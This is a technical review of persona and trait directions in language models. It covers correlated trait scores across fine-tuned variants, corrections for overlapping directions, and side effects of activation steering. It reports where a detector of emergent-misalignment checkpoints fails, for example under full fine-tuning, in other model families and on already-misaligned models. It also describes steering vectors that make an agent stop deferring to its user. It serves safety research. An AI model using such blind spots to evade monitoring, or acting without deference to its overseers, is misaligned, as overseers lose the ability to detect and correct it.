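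Pooling variants of different base models can also create correlations, as it may have done in Domingues and colleagues' study. Suppose one base model has four variants, one for each combination of a 0.1 or 0.2 drop in honesty and a 0.1 or 0.2 drop in harmlessness. A second model has four variants with the same pattern, but with drops of 0.5 or 0.6. Within each model the two traits are uncorrelated, but across all eight variants the correlation is 0.94, because the second model moved further on both. Subtracting each model's average before pooling reduces the correlation to zero. Real models also differ in how far their scores move. The reckless sports stories, for example, moved Llama's scores more than twice as far as Mistral's.

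For a fixed budget of training runs, it is therefore better to fine-tune one base model on many datasets than to repeat a few datasets with many seeds. A few repeats are still useful for estimating how much scores vary by chance. The datasets should also differ in the traits they affect, since a collection of only bad advice can show only how traits respond to bad advice. One way to get this variety is to follow *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trained separate LoRA adapters to strengthen or weaken individual traits from the standard five personality traits, so that the variants differ by design.

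### Where calibration fails

The detector's low error rates apply to new runs that resemble those used to train it. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to models trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints fairly well, giving a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe one 93% of the time, but the estimates were too low for the 6% threshold to catch every dangerous checkpoint. Trait scores completed almost all of their movement within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, compared with about 60 under LoRA. The scores moved in similar directions under both methods, but the same scores corresponded to different amounts of misalignment.

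Transfer between models was unpredictable. A random forest trained on the four smaller models found every dangerous checkpoint in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with 7.4% false alarms. It missed every dangerous checkpoint in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, even though one of the smaller models belonged to the same family. A new detector trained on the larger Qwen model's own runs missed 16.4%.

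The detector also needs enough dangerous training examples. In another test, the researchers removed all the bad-advice datasets from its training data and added the number sequences and the reckless sports stories. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Without the sports stories, it missed 68%. Qwen and Gemma then had no dangerous training examples and Llama had only three, and the detector missed every dangerous checkpoint in all three models. Mistral still had 65, most of them from the code and harmful-request data, and its detector missed 1.9%.

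The detector failed worst on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. The original version never raised an alarm at any threshold. A recalibrated version flagged every checkpoint when the threshold for danger was 15% or lower. At 20%, it missed 19% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of the safe ones.

A study of correlations needs a given change in score to mean roughly the same thing in every variant, though it doesn't need an alarm threshold. These results suggest using the same fine-tuning method, length of training and starting model for the whole set. If that isn't possible, the researcher should analyse the groups separately, because a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning could otherwise look like a link between traits.

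## Telling overlapping directions from traits that change together

The correlation between two trait scores depends on both how fine-tuning moved the variants and the angle between the two directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, shifts spread evenly over all directions gave malice and sycophancy scores with a correlation of 0.6, equal to the cosine between the two directions. The same correlation across real variants may therefore reflect only the overlap between the directions. Researchers can correct for overlap in several ways, each of which assumes something about how fine-tuning moves a model. On the same data, one correction can give a clear positive correlation and another none.

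### How overlap produces correlation

Let $D$ be the matrix whose rows are the trait directions. With seven traits and activations of 4,096 numbers, it has seven rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying it by a variant's activation shift gives the changes in all seven scores at once, $\Delta\mathbf s=D\,\Delta\mathbf h$. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the shifts across variants, the covariance matrix of the scores is

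$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta\mathbf s)=D\,C\,D^\top.$$

The simplest assumption is that the shifts are isotropic, which means that they vary equally in every direction. Then $C=\sigma^2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and

$$D\,C\,D^\top=\sigma^2DD^\top=\sigma^2G.$$

The Gram matrix $G$ contains the dot products between the directions. Because the directions have length one, these dot products are cosines, and the diagonal entries are all one. Every score therefore has the same variance, and the correlation between any two scores equals the cosine between their directions.

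For malice and sycophancy,

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first principal component weights both scores equally and accounts for 1.6/2 = 80% of the variance. It would be easy to mistake this for a general factor of bad character, although the shifts were random.

Ma and colleagues define the "persona correlation" of two traits as the cosine between their persona vectors. The name accurately describes scores across variants only if the shifts are isotropic. Suppose two directions are at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the shifts have a variance of 9 along the diagonal between them and 1 perpendicular to it. The scores then have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, even though the directions don't overlap. Conversely, the malice and sycophancy scores would be uncorrelated, despite the cosine of 0.6, if each rise of 1 in the first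 coordinate came with an average fall of 0.75 in the second.

### Correcting for overlap

Whitening transforms the scores so that isotropic shifts no longer make them correlate. The symmetric version, which treats all traits alike, is

$$\tilde{\mathbf s}=G^{-1/2}\,\Delta\mathbf s.$$

Under isotropic shifts, the whitened scores have covariance $G^{-1/2}(\sigma^2G)G^{-1/2}=\sigma^2I$, so their correlations are zero.

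Another approach is to ask how much of each direction one would have to add together to reproduce the shift. Least squares finds the amounts $\mathbf a$ that minimise $\lVert\Delta\mathbf h-D^\top\mathbf a\rVert^2$, and the solution is

$$\mathbf a=G^{-1}\,\Delta\mathbf s.$$

For each method, the table shows the result for a shift of length 1 along the malice direction and the correlation across many isotropic shifts.

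| Method | Malice | Sycophancy | Correlation under isotropic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Whitened scores | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Least-squares coordinates | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

Least squares attributes all of the movement in the single shift to malice, which seems to be the best answer for that shift. But across random shifts, it creates a negative correlation between the sycophancy and malice coordinates. Moving along the sycophancy direction also moves the model 0.6 times as far along the malice direction, so when the sycophancy coordinate is high, the malice coordinate has to be lower to compensate.

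Whitening and least squares define unlinked traits differently. Whitening gives a correlation of zero when the shifts are isotropic. Least squares gives zero when fine-tuning pushes the model along the malice and sycophancy directions themselves, by independent amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$, each with variance 1. The raw scores are then $a_1+0.6a_2$ and $0.6a_1+a_2$, which have variance 1.36, covariance 1.2 and therefore a correlation of 0.88. A raw correlation of 0.88 could therefore come from two traits that fine-tuning changes independently.

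For raw scores with equal variances, the conversion works out as follows:

| Raw correlation | Whitened | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.88 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The scores alone aren't enough to choose between these columns. Fine-tuning on a dataset designed to change one trait may well shift activations mostly along that trait's direction, which favours least squares. For datasets with no such target, assuming isotropic shifts is perhaps less bad, though still not good.

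A simpler method, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, makes the directions orthogonal one at a time. If the researcher starts with malice, its direction stays at (1, 0). The researcher then removes the part of the sycophancy direction that lies along malice and rescales the rest to length 1, which gives (0, 1). A shift of 1 along the original malice direction then raises malice by 1 and sycophancy by 0. If the researcher starts with sycophancy instead, the malice direction becomes (0.8, −0.6), and the same shift raises malice by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.6. Because the result depends on which trait comes first, this method makes sense only if there is a reason to put one trait ahead of another.

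Any correction also changes what the scores measure. If the two original directions have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, symmetric whitening gives new directions that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the old one, which is close enough to keep the name. If the original directions have a cosine of 0.9, the match between new and old falls to 0.85. Least squares also amplifies noise. If the shifts contain a small isotropic error, the error variance in each least-squares coordinate is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times that in the raw score, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two original directions. This factor is 1.6 at a cosine of 0.6 and 5.3 at 0.9.

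Most importantly, correcting for overlap can remove a real relation between the traits. Two directions may overlap because the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both traits, so that a push towards malice also makes it more sycophantic. In that case the raw scores (1, 0.6) describe the change correctly, and the least-squares coordinates (1, 0) omit the increase in sycophancy. Deciding which description is right requires evidence about behaviour and some idea of why the directions overlap.

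### Where the overlap comes from

Some traits are close in meaning, and a model trained on human writing can be expected to represent them similarly. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared this overlap with human judgement. They used 77 million ratings in which volunteers had placed fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two scales count as related if the same characters score high on both. For 385 of these scales, the researchers also built a direction in Qwen 2.5 7B from answers written in the manner of each end of the scale, then correlated every pair of directions.

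The human and model relations had a correlation of 0.77 over all 73,920 pairs of scales, and 0.71 without pairs from the same cluster of near-synonyms. So directions tend to point the same way if people think the traits go together, even when the words mean different things. Geng and colleagues stress that the match is structural and doesn't show that the model uses this geometry.

Part of the match may come from their prompts. To bring out a trait, they told the model to be a character known for it, choosing the five characters whom people rated most extreme at each pole of a scale. They filled the resulting 3,850 places across 385 scales with only 877 different characters. Scales that people consider related will often have shared characters, and therefore parts of their prompts. On the 220 scales that allowed a comparison, the correlation with human judgement was 0.78 when the prompts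 named both the trait and a character and 0.64 when they named only the trait, so most of the structure seems to remain without the character names.

The ratings capture impressions of people, which can differ from how traits actually go together in people. The directions for cruelty and dishonesty could overlap because readers assume that a cruel character is also dishonest. If Wang and colleagues are right that emergent misalignment comes from imitating a bad character, the same stereotype in the training text could also make the traits change together, so the overlap wouldn't necessarily be an artefact.

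A few broad contrasts account for much of the overlap. In Geng and colleagues' data, two components, which they identify with intellectual competence and social warmth, account for 59% of the variance among the 385 directions. Nghiem and colleagues' seven directions divide into desirable traits and the rest, and the average cosine between the two groups ranges from −0.20 in Qwen to −0.45 in Gemma. The mean absolute cosine over all 21 pairs is 0.24 in Qwen, 0.33 in Mistral, 0.37 in Llama and 0.42 in Gemma. If all pairs had their model's average cosine after aligning signs, the first component of isotropic shifts projected onto the seven directions would explain about 35% of the variance in the projections in Qwen and 50% in Gemma, compared with 14% if the directions were orthogonal.

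A manner of speaking can also affect the scores for several traits at once. When Geng and colleagues scored characters from their quoted lines, Little John's blunt speech made him look cold and self-interested, although people see him as a warm companion. A model that became blunter after fine-tuning might also look colder and more self-interested.

Overlap can also come from coordinates unrelated to the traits. In the earlier example, the mean difference was (5, 1), and the coordinates had standard deviations of 100 and 1. Suppose a second trait has a mean difference of (5, −1). The traits have opposite signs on the second coordinate, which separates their poles well, but the cosine between their directions is 0.92 because the noisy first coordinate dominates both. After dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, the cosine is −0.995. In models with such dominant coordinates, checking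 the cosines both with and without this scaling is worthwhile.

Finally, the prompts themselves can link two traits. Nghiem and colleagues' prompt against power-seeking, for example, asks for corrigibility. Suppose that power-seeking, corrigible and incorrigible prompts each move the activations by one unit, in perpendicular directions $\mathbf p$, $\mathbf c$ and $\mathbf u$. If all the prompts that suppress power-seeking ask for corrigibility, the power-seeking direction is proportional to $\mathbf p-\mathbf c$ and the corrigibility direction to $\mathbf c-\mathbf u$, so their cosine is −0.5. If only one of the five suppressing prompts asked for corrigibility, and the other four shared some unrelated content, the cosine would be about −0.11. Wording alone could therefore make the two directions look anywhere from slightly to strongly opposed. It would be better to define the opposite of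 power-seeking as indifference to influence, which doesn't require obedience.

### Why studies of the Big Five disagree

The Big Five are the standard personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Several studies have built directions for them, with different results. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) report a cosine of 0.68 between extraversion and openness, and 0.04 between extraversion and conscientiousness, which makes that pair almost orthogonal. Neuroticism has cosines between −0.41 and −0.55 with the other four. If activations shifted isotropically, the first principal component of the projections onto these five directions would have 52% of the variance, compared with 20% for orthogonal directions.

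Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the five traits share a low-dimensional space, because three principal components explain more than 90% of the variance among the trait directions in all four models they list. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because PCA normally subtracts the average first, after which five vectors span at most four dimensions. Three components would then explain 75% of the variance even if the original directions were orthogonal and equally long.

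By contrast, the regression directions in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* were close to orthogonal. The models and methods both differed, and the difference in methods could account for much of the disagreement.

Bhandari and colleagues took texts labelled high or low on a trait, standardised the activations at the last token, subtracted one group's mean from the other's, and combined the results from several layers. In the other study, Llama 3.3 70B filled in a 50-item questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters. It then answered ordinary questions while following the character's self-description. The researchers used linear regression to predict the questionnaire scores from the activations.

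Regression can remove overlap that a difference of means keeps. Suppose that two independent traits, each with variance 1, move activations along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and that isotropic noise with variance 0.8 is added to each coordinate. Comparing the means of high and low scorers recovers the two directions with their cosine of 0.6. The regression weights for the first trait are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.16&0.48\\0.48&1.44\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50\\-0.17\end{pmatrix},$$

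where the matrix is the covariance of the activations. For the second trait they are (0.17, 0.50), so the two sets of weights are exactly orthogonal. With less noise their cosine would be negative, approaching −0.6, and with more noise it would be positive. Near-orthogonal regression directions are therefore compatible with traits that overlap considerably in the activations.

Correlated labels can also make directions overlap. If texts written to show extraversion tend to show openness too, the difference of means for extraversion includes both traits. Suppose the two traits have orthogonal directions but their labels have a correlation of 0.5. The two mean differences are then proportional to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8.

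The regression directions may also be nearly orthogonal because of noise. The researchers first averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait. Ten items with five possible answers allow 41 different scores, so each regression fitted thousands of weights to at most 41 averaged points. Such a fit absorbs a lot of noise, and noise in high dimensions pushes cosines towards zero. But the directions can't be all noise, because those for one trait were reasonably similar whether the activations came from the prompt or the answer, and they separated adjectives that describe the two ends of each trait.

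A comparison within one model suggests that the overlap between directions depends on the method used to build them. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) built directions for four values that people may emphasise when discussing climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards the future. They used the same 1,255 questions and the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B for both methods. Directions calculated as the difference in mean activations between a persona prompt and a neutral prompt had cosines with each other from 0.58 to 0.80, while those from logistic-regression probes had cosines from −0.11 to 0.20.

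Pan and colleagues attribute the large overlap to a general tendency to be opinionated, because the main component of the mean-difference directions weights the four values almost equally. But they subtracted the same neutral activations from every persona, and this alone creates overlap. If four personas and the neutral prompt each moved the activations by the same amount, in five directions at right angles to one another, the cosine between any two of the four differences would be 0.5. Contrasting each trait with its own opposite avoids this source of overlap.

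The probes learned to recognise whether a question involves a value, whereas the mean differences show what changes when the model takes on a persona that holds that value. For a given value, the cosine between the two kinds of direction was at most 0.09. A researcher who switched to probes of this sort to reduce the overlap between persona vectors would therefore also be measuring something different.

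For correlations across variants, $G$ has to come from the exact directions used for scoring, because cosines from another study are a poor guide to how much overlap to expect, even for traits with the same names. $G$ also depends on which traits are included. In Llama 3.2 3B, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Pan and colleagues' $G$ rose from 24 with four values to 330 with twelve. At such ratios, some combinations of traits hardly differ from one another, and least-squares coordinates would consist largely of amplified noise. Bhandari and colleagues made only strongly overlapping pairs orthogonal, because doing so for all five traits weakened steering.

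### Three controls in the seven-trait study

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the overlap between their seven directions explained the dominant first component of their scores. They whitened the scores with $G^{-1/2}$ and repeated the analysis. They compared the raw scores with a null model of 1,000 random draws, each of which replaced every activation shift with a random one of the same length. They also ran PCA on the activation shifts without using the trait directions. The figures below are percentages of variance. The column for random shifts gives the value that only 5% of the random draws exceeded.

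| Model | First component, raw scores | First component, whitened scores | Raw scores with random shifts | First component of the shifts themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 50.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4 | 90.3 | 66.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.9 | 89.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| All four pooled | 78.6 | 56.9 | 54.5 | – |

Within each model, the first component kept between 67.2% and 98.3% of the variance after whitening, and before whitening it exceeded the random-shift threshold by 16.5 to 27.9 points. Isotropic shifts and overlapping directions are therefore not enough to explain it. Whitening made little difference in Mistral, Qwen and Gemma and rather more in Llama. The largest drop, from 78.6% to 56.9%, was in the pooled data, which is where the study's headline figure comes from. (It would be wrong to compare the whitened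 figures with the random-shift column, since the latter still includes the effect of overlap.)

After whitening, though, the PCA result describes the shifts more than the seven traits. The rows of $G^{-1/2}D$ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the same seven-dimensional subspace as the original directions, so PCA on whitened scores is PCA on the part of each shift that lies in this subspace. Any other seven independent directions in the subspace would give the same percentage, whatever traits they represented. A high percentage shows that fine-tuning moved the model mainly along one line within the subspace. It doesn't show, for instance, that honesty and harmlessness fall together. Testing that requires the whitened correlation between those two scores.

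If all the variants moved along one line, as in the earlier example of a single feature, scores on any two directions not at right angles to that line would have a correlation of 1 or −1. This would be true even of two random directions, although their scores would be tiny. Low-dimensional drift produces strong correlations between almost any set of scores, even those for unrelated traits.

PCA on the shifts themselves has a further problem, because the 12 runs per model come from only four datasets. If the seeds agreed perfectly, the first component would have to explain at least a third of the variance. It could explain more even if the four datasets moved a model in completely unrelated directions. In that case, it would explain 62% if one shift were twice as long as the others, and 78% if it were three times as long. The observed values, from 36.9% to 77.9%, all fall between a third and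 78%.

Nghiem and colleagues' null model randomised each of the 12 runs separately, so the threshold for this test was only 12.8–24.2%. They also found that five components explained at least 96.9% of the variance in the shifts, but four unrelated datasets would produce that too, since three components would be enough. The random-shift test of the trait scores also treats the runs as independent, and its thresholds would be higher if it shifted the seeds for each dataset together.

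Nearly all the datasets moved Llama's and Gemma's scores the same way along the main component. This is better evidence for a common direction, because unrelated shifts would often have had opposite signs. But the benign controls suggest that fine-tuning in general has this effect. The isotropic null is also easy to reject, because any shared effect of training would make the shifts depart from random directions even if no two traits were linked.

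Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven traits as a joint coordinate system rather than as separate measures of behaviour. This is enough to detect misaligned variants, but not to show that two named traits change together. Their controls rule out the possibility that two traits appear to change together only because their directions overlap and random movement registers on both. The controls do not rule out the more likely explanation, that a shared shift registers on both.

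### Choosing a better baseline

A more demanding null model would use realistic shifts. If a researcher has a set of benign variants whose shifts have covariance $C_0$, the correlation to expect between traits $a$ and $b$ from ordinary fine-tuning is

$$r_0=\frac{\mathbf d_a^\top C_0\,\mathbf d_b}{\sqrt{(\mathbf d_a^\top C_0\,\mathbf d_a)(\mathbf d_b^\top C_0\,\mathbf d_b)}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two scores across the benign variants, so computing it doesn't require estimating the full matrix $C_0$. It includes both overlap and any shift common to fine-tuning. In the earlier example with orthogonal directions and shifts concentrated on the diagonal, $r_0$ would be 0.8, and a correlation of 0.85 among harmful variants would be only slightly higher. One can also whiten with $DC_0D^\top$ in place of $G$ if there are more benign variants than traits, preferably many more. This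 whitening would still remove a real link between two traits if benign training moves them together for the same reason that harmful training does.

The researcher can also keep the shifts, replace the directions with many random sets that have the same cosines as the real ones, and compute the scores again. Each random set is $G^{1/2}Q$, where $G$ is the matrix of cosines and the rows of $Q$ are random orthogonal unit vectors. If these sets usually produce a first component as large as the real one, its size is not evidence about the traits. Directions for style, such as verbosity or formality, are a harder test than random ones because they have a meaning in the model. A correlation between honesty and harmlessness is more informative if neither score correlates as strongly with verbosity.

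It also helps to know how much of the movement the trait directions capture. The share of a shift's squared length that lies in the trait subspace is

$$\frac{\lVert G^{-1/2}\Delta\mathbf s\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\mathbf h\rVert^2}.$$

For seven random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the expected share is 7/4,096, or about 0.17%. A share near that level would suggest that the scores reflect a small projection of some unrelated change, even if the scores correlate strongly. A much larger share would show that fine-tuning moves the model substantially within the subspace, but not which of the overlapping traits is responsible.

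Whichever baseline the researcher uses, the random draws should treat each dataset as one unit and keep its seeds together. This limits how small a *p*-value a small study can reach. With four datasets, there are only 24 ways to reassign one trait's scores among them, so even the most extreme arrangement has a *p*-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. With 21 pairs of traits, no single pair would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Eight datasets allow 40,320 arrangements, which is enough to test all the pairs.

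## Testing by steering whether overlap predicts behaviour

The cosine between two trait directions measures how much they overlap in a model's activations, and steering can show whether that overlap affects behaviour. If malice and sycophancy overlap because the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both, adding the malice direction while it writes should also make its answers more sycophantic. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind and found that steering with their toxic-persona feature produced illegal recommendations but no extra factual errors. Researchers have since tested dozens of behaviours at once and found that the cosines only loosely predict the side effects.

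### What the cosines would predict

The researcher steers the model along the direction for trait $a$ at several strengths and scores its answers for every trait. Repeating this for every direction gives a table $M$, where $M_{ab}$ is the change in the score for trait $b$ per unit of steering along the direction for trait $a$. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the others are side effects.

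For small pushes, each entry is approximately

$$M_{ab}=\mathbf d_a\cdot\mathbf g_b,$$

where $\mathbf g_b$ is the gradient of behaviour $b$, the direction in which a small change in activations raises that behaviour fastest. The trait direction $\mathbf d_b$ comes from comparing two sets of prompts, whereas $\mathbf g_b$ depends on what the later layers do with the activation. If the two point the same way for every trait, the side effects are proportional to the cosines $\mathbf d_a\cdot\mathbf d_b$, apart from a scale factor for each behaviour. Otherwise, the cosines can be wrong about both the size and the sign.

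### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They used about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to build a direction for each of 67 behaviours, such as empathy, initiative, use of analogies and strictness in refusing. Some directions did not reliably change the behaviour they were built for, which left 47 to 52 usable directions per model. They still measured the behaviours whose directions failed.

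The researchers steered each model on 96 prompts from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a change in behaviour is visible only where the behaviour has a chance to appear. They sampled four answers to each prompt at each of five steering strengths. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt and behaviour, the researchers fitted a line to the 20 scores against steering strength. Each entry in the table is the average slope of these lines over the prompts. The full table took about 128,000 answers per model.

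| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Variance in side effects explained by the plain cosine | 6.1% | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Variance explained by the best similarity measure | 21.5% | 23.2% | 19.4% |
| Pairs whose two effects have opposite signs | 39 | 95 | 53 |

Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20–0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative.

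To see how much of the variation in side effects the cosines explain, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line from cosine to side effect on the rest, and predicted the effects that involved the missing one. They also tried variants, such as rescaling the directions by the covariance of ordinary activations before taking the cosine. No variant explained more than about 23% of the variance. This figure is somewhat inflated because they picked the best variant for each model after seeing the results, and the best variant was not the same in every model.

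Developers sometimes compare a steering vector with the model's refusal direction and treat a low cosine as a sign that the vector is safe. This check also failed in all three models, where the cosine had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) recommends running several safety benchmarks instead. Its persona vectors mostly improved safety, except for a sycophancy vector in Llama.

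The cosines do so poorly partly because some behaviours are easy to move, so the size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is affected. By itself, the behaviour that the judge scored explains 34–49% of the variance in size, while the behaviour that the researchers steered explains 5–15%. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when they combined persona vectors in pairs. The vectors interfered destructively only when steering could strengthen both traits, and traits that the model already showed by default stayed stable.

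### Why a symmetric measure can't predict opposite effects

In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with a significant effect in both directions, 18–26% have opposite signs like this. These opposite signs are unlikely to be noise, because 39 of 39 such pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen passed a stricter test of both effects together.

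The cosine between $a$ and $b$ is the same in both directions, so any prediction based on it must give both effects the same sign. When the effects have opposite signs, the prediction will be wrong about one of them. This applies to every symmetric measure of similarity.

Opposite effects can arise in the two-dimensional example, where the malice direction is (1, 0) and the sycophancy direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose malicious behaviour responds to activations along $\mathbf g_m=(1,0)$ and sycophantic behaviour along $\mathbf g_s=(-0.5,1.625)$. Each direction then raises its own behaviour by 1 per unit of steering. Steering towards sycophancy also raises malice by 0.6, as the cosine predicts, but steering towards malice lowers sycophancy by 0.5, because 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1.625 = −0.5.

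When the effects of two directions on each other's traits have opposite signs, they can nearly cancel out across fine-tuned variants. Suppose again that fine-tuning pushes the variants along the two directions by independent amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ with variance 1. Malicious behaviour changes by $a_1+0.6a_2$ and sycophantic behaviour by $-0.5a_1+a_2$, so their covariance is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 and their correlation is only about 0.08. The behaviour scores would show almost no co-movement, even though each direction considerably affects the other trait's behaviour. The activation scores would still have a correlation of 0.88. Neither correlation would reveal these opposite effects, but steering along each direction would.

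### Making the Big Five directions orthogonal

Another way to test the role of overlap is to remove it and see whether the side effects disappear. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, did this for the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They steered each model towards the high and low ends of a trait, had it answer interview-style questions, and asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. They measured the effect as the rating after steering high minus the rating after steering low.

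With the original directions, steering openness in Llama changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5, so the largest side effect was bigger than the intended effect. The researchers then made the directions orthonormal with the symmetric method, which treats all traits alike. Steering openness with the new directions changed openness by 2.9 points and neuroticism by −3.0. The next table gives all the effects in Llama with orthonormal directions. Each column is a steered trait, and each row shows how much one trait's rating changed.

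| Change in | Steering openness | Steering conscientiousness | Steering extraversion | Steering agreeableness | Steering neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

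The openness direction affected extraversion slightly more than openness, although the two traits' directions are at right angles. Ministral gave similar results for most traits. Its neuroticism direction barely changed neuroticism but lowered extraversion by about a point.

These results rule out the simple idea that orthogonal directions give independent traits. They are weaker evidence that overlap plays no part, partly because the new directions are at right angles to one another but not to the original directions of the other traits. In the two-dimensional example, symmetric orthogonalisation turns the malice direction into (0.95, −0.32), which still has a dot product of 0.32 with the original sycophancy direction. Even if the original directions described the model perfectly, the side effect would only fall from 0.60 to 0.33 per unit of intended effect.

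Second, many of the effects are close to 3 or above, and the largest possible difference on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4. Steering this strong may push several traits to the ends of the scale, where a weaker side effect would hardly show. Repeating the experiment at lower strengths would help, as would removing from one steering vector only its component along the other trait's original direction. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) includes a removal test of this kind, using pairs of behaviours in a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B.

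Orthogonalisation also made the text less fluent. Fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when the researchers steered towards high openness, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when they steered towards low openness. In their earlier study of the Big Five, Bhandari and colleagues had suggested a reason: removing what the traits share moves the directions away from the model's natural activations.

### Five agentic traits and one choice

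Directions can also be nearly orthogonal without any correction and still have similar effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, then used the autoencoder's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a vector in activation space. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086.

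The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, then worked through 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. The table gives the effects of steering in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). Autonomy means never asking the user, tool use is the number of other tool calls, and risk is the share of calls that run code or write files.

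| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Autonomy | Tool use | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the model ask less, and even the deference vector made it less deferential. Yap concludes that they mostly change a single choice, whether to act or defer to the user. What the model did instead of asking still depended on the vector. At its most effective strength, the tool-use vector produced 88% web searches, while the autonomy vector produced roughly equal amounts of searching and running code.

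The evidence for a single choice is good for three of the vectors and doubtful for the other two. A run without tool calls contains no question to the user, so it counts as autonomous even if the model has stopped functioning as an agent. Runs without tool calls made up 38% of the total without steering and 70% at the setting Yap reports for risk calibration. Yap describes the persistence and risk vectors as suppressing questions without replacing them with other actions, so their 1.29 probably does not reflect initiative. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors did raise the number of other tool calls, which Yap counts separately.

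Most of the cosines also mean little because they compare vectors from different layers. The one pair from the same layer, tool use and risk calibration, had a cosine of −0.065, but the risk vector is one of the two doubtful ones. The study therefore gives a plausible but imperfect example of separate directions with a common effect.

### When overlapping directions have small side effects

Steering can also have a much smaller effect on a second trait even when the two traits' vectors overlap strongly. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built persona vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait, and the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60. Steering with the nervous vector at strength 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100. Carelessness rose from 2.8 to 18.2, which is 18% of the increase in nervousness.

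The careless vector raises the carelessness score to 83.8 at strength 1, so the nervous vector's score of 18.2 at strength 2 can't be put down to carelessness being hard to change. If the two vectors have similar lengths, the nervous vector at strength 2 moves the activation 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 vector lengths along the careless direction, further than the careless vector does at strength 1. If only the position along that direction mattered, the model should have become very careless. The low score suggests that the rest of the movement counteracted most of the effect, or that careless behaviour also depends on something else in the careless vector.

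The same two vectors also had opposite effects on a third behaviour. The unsteered model complied with 25.3% of harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The nervous vector at strength 1 lowered this to 21.1%, and the careless vector raised it to 29.1%. The differences are small, but they are evidence against the idea that similar directions have similar side effects.

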